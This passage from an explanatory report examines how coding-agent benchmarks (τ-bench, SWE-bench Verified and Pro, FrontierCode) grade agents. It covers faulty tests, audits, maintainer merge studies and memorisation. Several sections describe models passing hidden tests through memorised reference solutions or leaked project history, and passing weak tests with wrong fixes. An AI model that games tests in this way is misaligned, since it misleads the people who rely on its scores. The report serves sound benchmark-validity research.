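| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

GPT-5 went from last to first among the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both scored about 70%, close to the estimated ceiling, and after the corrections their scores were ten points apart. Some of the increase may come from clearer instructions, which can make a task easier, rather than from better grading. Anthropic's corrections also raised its newest model's score the most, which is a reason for someone else to check them.

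Princeton's HAL group removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. The removed tasks include some with wrong passenger details and some that ask for flights on past dates.

For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a telecom section in which the agent has to talk a simulated customer through fixing their phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. The grader runs short checks on the final state, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing the full database, so it can accept more than one final state. They also verified that each task stays unsolved until every step of its solution is complete, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. But the grader's checks can miss unwanted changes elsewhere that a full comparison would catch. Opus 4.5 scored 98.2%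 on the telecom section, which leaves little room to separate strong models.

Sierra has also revised the older sections. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* reports that an audit of the simulated customers led the company to patch faults such as conversations that ended too early. The benchmark's code repository, *tau2-bench*, lists more than 75 later task fixes based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues, including removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions.

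These repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. One release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored runs and found that 77 verdicts changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. The changes reversed the relative ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Regrading can also introduce errors. When Sierra's software regraded four sets of telecom runs, it failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software reported them as ordinary results. Since release 2.0.0, Sierra has kept results from the 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

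## How SWE-bench uses hidden unit tests to define a fix

τ-bench's comparison with a single expected result wouldn't work for software bugs, which rarely have only one correct fix. SWE-bench therefore runs the agent's code instead of comparing it with the reference solution. A change counts as a fix if it passes a set of unit tests that the agent never sees. Those tests come from the software project where the bug occurred, and its developers wrote them to check their own fix. As a result, they can reject other correct fixes and accept wrong ones.

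### From a merged code change to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user opens an *issue* to report a bug or request a feature. A developer may respond with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project's code.

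Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code with and without the developer's fix. They kept a pull request only if the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. The developer's fix is the reference solution, and the agent sees neither that nor the tests. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its edits and runs two groups of tests:

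- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. They check whether the agent resolved the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both with and without the reference solution. They check whether the agent broke anything that used to work.

The run scores 1 if every test in both groups passes, and otherwise 0. In one sound task, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right expression, regardless of how the agent stopped the crash.

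Unlike the silent agent on τ-bench, an agent that does nothing on SWE-bench can't pass, because every task has at least one test that the old code fails. But the tests often provide little evidence about the fix itself, since 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The median task has another 51 tests, which check behaviour that should stay the same.

### What Verified and Pro changed

Some of these tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass, the agent's code must issue a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion that the agent can't see.

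OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the removed tasks had been unfair.

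The developers had no scale for rating tests as too weak, though they could mention the problem in a free-text comment. The screening mainly targeted false fails and gave little protection against false passes.

In September 2025, Scale AI released a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. The public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which set conditions on reusing the code. Deng and colleagues expected these conditions to keep the code out of the training data of commercial models.

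Pro also gives the agent more detail about what the tests check. Each task comes with a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of functions that the tests use. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements name the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests that reject valid solutions, but the requirements also help the agent work out what to build, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that the tests may still reject some correct solutions.

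### Tests that reject correct fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It found unfair tests in many tasks that had passed the 2024 screening.

One of them, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user asks the tool to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. For a variable marked as text, the user wants the diagram to show "a : String". The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could produce the diagram the user wants with a function of another name, or with no new function. But then Python can't find `get_annotation` when the grader loads the test file and stops with an error, so the agent fails before any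 test in that file has checked the diagram.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover more work than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The agent is given only one issue, which reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. The tests check all three fixes, and OpenAI's models often made the requested change correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

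OpenAI found these cases by auditing the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
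| Tests check for unstated functionality | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. Across all 500 tasks in Verified, the 82 that the audit found faulty make up about one in six. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a sample selected for failures helps to explain how grading goes wrong but can't give the rate for a whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have faults too. Since o3 solved them reliably, a fix can evidently pass their tests, but the tests might still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

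If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown OpenAI noticed could therefore have come from the benchmark as much as from the models.

### Memorised solutions and unstated requirements

A model can pass a test that checks for an unstated requirement if its training data included the reference solution. The issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench Verified are all public, and language models train on large amounts of public code. A model trained on the pylint fix may reproduce its function name, `get_annotation`. An equally good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably choose a different name and fail the test.

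OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests for the web framework Django use a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter, dated it to about Django 4.1 or 4.2, and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It had apparently learned about the parameter from Django's release notes.

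To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact two-line fix for one issue after a short hint, although a good programmer might have written the same lines unaided. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which is stronger evidence of memorisation. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could have revealed them, so a separate model checked the clearest cases for leaks.

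Later scores on Verified went well past the theoretical ceiling of 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a June table in R&D World (2026). That is about 23 failures in 500 tasks, so even if every failure was on a faulty task, the model passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered some solutions and guessed others from the style of the surrounding code, and some of the 82 tasks may have been fairer than OpenAI's reviewers thought, but the score doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

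Wu and colleagues emphasise that memorisation and poor tests are separate problems. A new task can have weak tests, and a model can pass excellent tests with a solution it remembers. In the second case, the code fixes the bug, so outcome validity holds, but task validity fails because the agent can pass without being able to work out the fix.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Ganhotra (2026) uses this reversal to argue for published audits in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI's audit of Pro's 731 public tasks began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts.

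Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

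The reviewers found four main kinds of fault:

- The tests require implementation details that the task doesn't specify.
- The task description leaves out a requirement that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- The task description points the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

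SWE-bench Pro's lists of requirements were meant to prevent the first two faults. The third fault makes a task easier, while the other three usually make it harder.

Because so many tasks are broken, the best scores on Pro look too high. OpenAI reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Larger budgets may explain some of this improvement, since the starting figure matches GPT-5's score in the runs that Deng and colleagues limited to $2 per task. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit but 41.8% in their main results, for which they mention no cost limit.

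The final figure of 80.3%, which R&D World lists for Claude Mythos 5, means about 587 passes. Simple counting shows how many of them must have come from broken tasks:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks among the 587 passes | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault was weak tests | 30 | 69 |
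| Fewest passes on tasks with other main faults | 26 | 36 |
| Possible success rate on the remaining tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

The third row assumes that the model passed every task not judged broken. Even then, it must have passed 56 or 105 broken tasks. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, but at least 26 or 36 were on tasks with unstated requirements, misleading descriptions or similar faults.

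A "broken" task is therefore not always impossible to pass. A test that rejects many correct fixes may accept one that happens to use the expected name, and a capable model can sometimes infer that name from nearby code. Memorisation may also have helped models pass. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch announcement includes a note that AI labs had seen evidence of memorisation on Pro. Agents may also find the solution in the project's recorded history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific AI model, changed Pro's official set-up to prevent this.

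The last row of the table gives the possible success rates on the remaining tasks. The rate is 70% or 73% if the model passed every broken task, and rises to 100% if it passed as few of them as possible. If OpenAI published its verdict on each task, anyone could narrow this range by recalculating the scores without the broken ones. Ganhotra criticises the company for keeping these verdicts private after both audits.

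### Tests that accept wrong fixes

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the reference solution and the agents' fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something.

One case comes from seaborn, a charting library. The issue is a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test covers only data in which both inputs have missing values. An IBM agent's fix removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but would fail if a value were missing only from *x*.

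The additional tests exposed weak grading in 26 of the 500 tasks and rejected 92 fixes that had passed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found errors in the software that reads the test results. For example, if a test's record ran over two lines, the software could read a comment as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed more fixes that had wrongly passed, bringing the total to 169.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. They first had GPT-5 write tests for the parts of the code that the reference solution affects. They then had it write deliberately faulty fixes that still passed the original tests, and add new tests to catch those fixes.

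The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 fixes from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) calculate in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the new tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. At the median rate, an agent with a score of 75% would drop to about 62%. The differences between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are much smaller than these drops.

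A rejected fix isn't necessarily wrong. In one Django task, the issue is about changing how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' fixes don't. The new test uses a password stored as a number, so those fixes fail. A careful programmer might well handle that case, but the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention it. The new test may therefore check for work that nobody requested, as the tests in the sympy task do.

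Yu, Cao and colleagues knew about this risk. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where the tests were tied too closely to the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests. Without these tasks, the share of rejected fixes would have been 15.2%. They also examined 100 rejected fixes and classified 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete. But they aimed to sort the errors by type, which is a weaker check than asking independent reviewers whether each fix was wrong.

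Another study of Verified, PatchDiff, shows how hard that question can be. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, it covered 877 passing fixes by three systems. When the researchers ran all the projects' existing tests, including those that SWE-bench leaves out, 68 fixes (7.8%) failed. New tests showed that 260 fixes behaved differently from the reference solution. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue didn't make clear what the program should do.

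The estimate of false passes depends heavily on the added tests. UTBoost's tests reject 1% of the 11,041 fixes that SWE-ABS examined, while the SWE-ABS tests reject almost 20%. PatchDiff's 7.8% is harder to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, but it misses faults that those developers never tested for. The true rate on Verified is probably above 7.8%, and may be below the SWE-ABS figure if more of the SWE-ABS tests are too strict.

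Pro's tasks are harder than Verified's, but its tests don't seem to be stronger. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on Verified. OpenAI's audit found weak tests in only 4.1% to 9.4% of Pro's tasks. It may have missed some, because its reviewers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on failed attempts, which are rare when tests are weak enough for every agent to pass.

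For a given set of fixes, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass, so it can't make a wrongly rejected fix pass. A new test removes false passes if it checks something the issue requires, but creates false fails if it checks a detail of the reference solution. Even perfect tests of behaviour wouldn't show whether a project's maintainers would want to merge the code.

### Writing the tests for the benchmark

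These faults are a strong argument against borrowing tests from old pull requests, but a weaker one against unit tests in general. A benchmark's designers can instead write the task and the tests together, and make sure each test checks something the agent was told to do. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this in *GameEngineBench*, a set of 110 programming tasks from nine projects built with Unreal Engine 5, a widely used system for making video games.

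For each task, La and colleagues removed a working feature from a game and wrote a description of how it should behave. The agent has to rebuild the feature without seeing the tests. La and colleagues traced 1,032 of the benchmark's 1,114 tests to specific requirements in the descriptions. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, only two failed solely on the remaining tests.

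The tests check isolated pieces of code and also run the game. If the missing feature is a player's health, a simple test can check that the code subtracts damage correctly. Another test starts a networked game and checks that a second player's computer receives the new health value. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one test in a complete game session. Without those tests, the agents' scores would have been 13 to 21 points higher.

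La and colleagues made 567 faulty copies of the reference solutions to measure how well the tests catch mistakes. The tests rejected 550 of them (97%). This estimate is optimistic because the researchers had used the same copies to find and repair weak tests.

They also had two game-development experts check 195 graded submissions against the task descriptions, and the experts upheld every verdict. Both experts reviewed 30 of the submissions. They initially agreed on 27 and settled the other three through discussion. If the verdicts were independent, finding no errors in 195 would make an error rate above about 2% unlikely. But the submissions came from only 39 tasks, so a fault in one of the other 71 could have gone undetected. The three disagreements arose because descriptions were unclear and the experts were unsure how to interpret the submissions' behaviour, so even purpose-written tasks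 can be open to interpretation.

The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, passed 46.4% of the tasks, and 43 tasks were not passed by any agent. On SWE-bench, tasks that no agent passes are a reason to suspect the tests, but that reason is weaker here because the reference solutions pass consistently and the experts found no wrongly failed submissions in their sample.

This approach takes more work than collecting pull requests, and La and colleagues have shown that it works only for one kind of programming. OpenAI nevertheless reached a similar conclusion from its audit of Pro and now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

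### The coding benchmarks that developers report now

Developers have been slow to abandon the SWE-bench family. Anthropic included Verified in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to R&D World's table, although Dong, Zhan and Hu date the last Verified score reported for a flagship model to April. The table also lists scores on Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. In August, a month after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, *Intern-S2-Preview* reported results on Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

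Newer model launches also include results from other tests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists results for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and on the Coding Agent Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic has also reported results on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that applies the standards of production software. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compared with about 80% on Pro.

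Some developers also report results on private benchmarks. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, and the coding company Cursor's CursorBench. Keeping tasks private makes them harder for models to memorise, but prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in the pylint and sympy tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from private benchmarks, come with the results of a manual review, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any subset of tasks known to be cleaner.

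## Whether maintainers would merge code that passes the tests

Maintainers can still reject a code change that passes every hidden test. They usually also want it to follow the project's style, include its own tests and documentation, and be easy for the next programmer to work on. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared test results with this kind of review in two studies. In both, many changes that passed the tests weren't ready to merge.

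### Fifteen changes that METR reviewed itself

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, examines why experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly with AI in an earlier experiment, even though models could do many benchmark tasks that take people about an hour. METR gave 18 issues from that experiment to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a very large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

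In 38% of runs, give or take 19 points, the agent's code passed all the tests that those developers had written. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR threw out runs in which it had found the developer's solution online. METR's staff then took one random run for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge the change without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough. The table converts METR's percentages into numbers of changes:

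| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for major parts of the work | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Faults in formatting, data types or other automated style checks | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor code, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

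Only the right-hand column shows problems that passing tests miss, and it covers four changes. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems are common than that passing changes are never mergeable.

One of the reviewed changes adds a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The developers' 26 test cases are thorough, and METR considers the agent's code functionally identical to the human version. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters instead of using the library's function, added redundant checks, and didn't write adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate for the four passing changes was 26 minutes, about a third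 of the time the developers had needed for a whole issue. METR calls these estimates rough and subjective.

Some of the work may be missing because of how the agent was prompted. The prompt included instructions to run the project's style checks and to include any code used for testing, but it didn't mention documentation. METR suggests that prompts written for each project, with good examples, could close part of the gap. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of either project, so they had to judge each project's standards using the human solution as a guide.

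### Four maintainers and 296 changes

The March 2026 study used real maintainers and a much larger sample. METR recruited two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. All three projects supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, plus Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The tasks came from a set of 95, about a fifth of the benchmark. METR's main analysis covers the 265 changes that had passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 had failed them.

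The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested revisions and gave the main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. It told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might remember a change from the project's history or recognise the style of AI-written code.

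Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. But the maintainers didn't have the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change, because METR couldn't keep them active on old versions of the code.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes used as a baseline, although the projects had merged all of them. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary, and divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

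On average, the merge rate was 35 points lower than the score on the hidden tests, or 24 points lower after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By these averages, maintainers would not have merged about four in ten passing changes, even after the adjustment. METR puts the share at roughly half.

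Dividing by 68% is the standard correction for a grader that rejects 32% of good changes but never accepts a bad one. If maintainers sometimes accept bad changes, the true merge rate is lower and the gap is wider. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

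METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the hidden tests. That doesn't always hold, since OpenAI found that some of Verified's tests reject correct submissions. METR checked failed changes on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. Correcting for this rate barely altered the results, but METR hadn't chosen those changes at random.

### Why the maintainers said no

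The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting changes fell into three groups: the change didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Changes in the first two groups are false passes even by SWE-bench's own standard, because the hidden tests are supposed to catch those faults. Poor code isn't necessarily a false pass by that standard, since a verbose change that ignores the project's conventions can still fix the bug.

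The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. They objected to the code quality of most of the extra passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the sampled tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

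Maintainers' fussiness about small details doesn't explain most of the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable. METR also asked maintainers how far each change had got towards being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human-written changes met this lower bar, but the models' scores were still only about half as high as their scores on the tests.

METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures involve a good deal of extrapolation, because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but not that the overstatement is growing. The merge rate seemed to improve 9.6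 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect stricter project standards or just a stricter reviewer.

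METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work, often more than once. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and METR warns that newer models might do better. The 24-point gap was measured on those agents in three projects, so it is a poor guide to how much to subtract from a current model's score.

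### How FrontierCode applies a maintainer's standard

Having maintainers review every change is too slow for a benchmark that AI developers want to run on each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to write down the maintainers' standards in advance. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark's 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

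The agent gets a short description of the job and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, since the agent is supposed to work out the rest from the code. Scripts and language models then check the result:

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the code works | Runs hidden unit tests |
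| Whether the code works, when many designs are possible | A language model adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together, then the tests run |
| Build, style and existing features | Runs commands and looks for errors |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| Scope of the change | A script checks which files and how many lines changed, and a model may check where the edits fall |
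| Code quality | A model judge scores the change against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests keeps them from failing a working fix over a function's name, as some of SWE-bench's tests do. But a model allowed to edit the tests, or even the agent's code, might also hide a real mistake. The check on the agent's own tests can also accept a useless test, because any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the original code, where that function doesn't exist.

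Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on, or a *non-blocker*, such as readability. A change that misses any blocker scores 0, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting and reports the average for the best setting.

The task authors also tested their criteria by writing deliberately wrong or lazy solutions to see whether any would pass, and Devin looked for further loopholes. They wrote valid solutions that differed from the reference solution to see whether the criteria were too rigid. They then wrote four solutions of different quality for each task and checked that the scores spread out as intended. A lead reviewer and a Cognition researcher inspected every task, and researchers solved a random subset to check that the instructions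 were clear.

These checks are more extensive than most benchmarks get, but Lu and colleagues don't describe a blind review like METR's, in which maintainers decided whether to merge agents' changes without knowing the grader's verdicts. Such a review would be the most direct way to find out whether maintainers would merge code that passes FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% reduction in grading errors, but they don't explain how they decided which verdicts were wrong. They describe the reduction in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer false passes and false failures than other leading benchmarks.

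### FrontierCode 2.0 and its scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and adds security fixes and performance work. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria test *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements the agent should be able to infer. For example, if the instruction describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

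More blockers lower scores even if agents do equally well on each one. Suppose an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting any blocker. It would pass a task with ten blockers about 60% of the time, but one with fourteen only 49% of the time. Cognition published these scores for both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
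| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 separates the models much more clearly, with 28 points between the best and the worst instead of 11. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its runs must have met every blocker, since no run can score more than 1, and the true share is higher if any of those runs lost points on other criteria. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes.

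FrontierCode scores also depend on the version and the set of tasks. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The Decoder lists the same 13.4% next to Claude Fable 5's 29.3%, so its June score evidently refers to the hardest 50 and isn't comparable with 49.1% on version 2.0. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on the hardest 100 in version 1.1, 12 points more than in the original.

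The harness, meaning the software around the model, also varies. The *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models run in harnesses including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. A difference between two models' scores may therefore be partly due to their harnesses. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

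Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin and trains SWE-2, one of the models in the table. Pan and colleagues write that the company has been refining the same principles of good software engineering in both FrontierCode and its training. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition used the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as a headline result. Seven weeks later, it published a score of 23.9% on version 2.0, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models. Publishing the lower score suggests that Cognition was not tilting the benchmark towards its own product, although the drop might also mean that SWE-2's training had suited the older version unusually well.

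Cognition also depends on companies it ranks. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads Cognition's research and helped create FrontierCode, recommends Claude Fable 5 for running Devin overnight. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but outsiders can't audit FrontierCode's tasks as they did SWE-bench's, because Cognition keeps them private.

### Whether "mergeable" is a better definition of correct

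One FrontierCode task shows both the appeal of the standard and the trouble with it. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ project and use it for all the program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the right text, but the change fails a blocker and scores zero.

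Lu and colleagues defend the blocker on the grounds that if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. A unit test that compares today's output can't detect this. But a maintainer would probably leave a comment, and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes. Scoring this change the same as one that doesn't work at all hides a difference that matters to anyone who uses the code.

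Real merge decisions are also an unreliable standard for correctness. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions. One of its automated audits found a security vulnerability in merged code. FrontierCode's criteria are therefore closer to what maintainers think they should accept, after many hours of thought, than to what they usually accept. This probably makes the verdicts more consistent but less like actual merge decisions.

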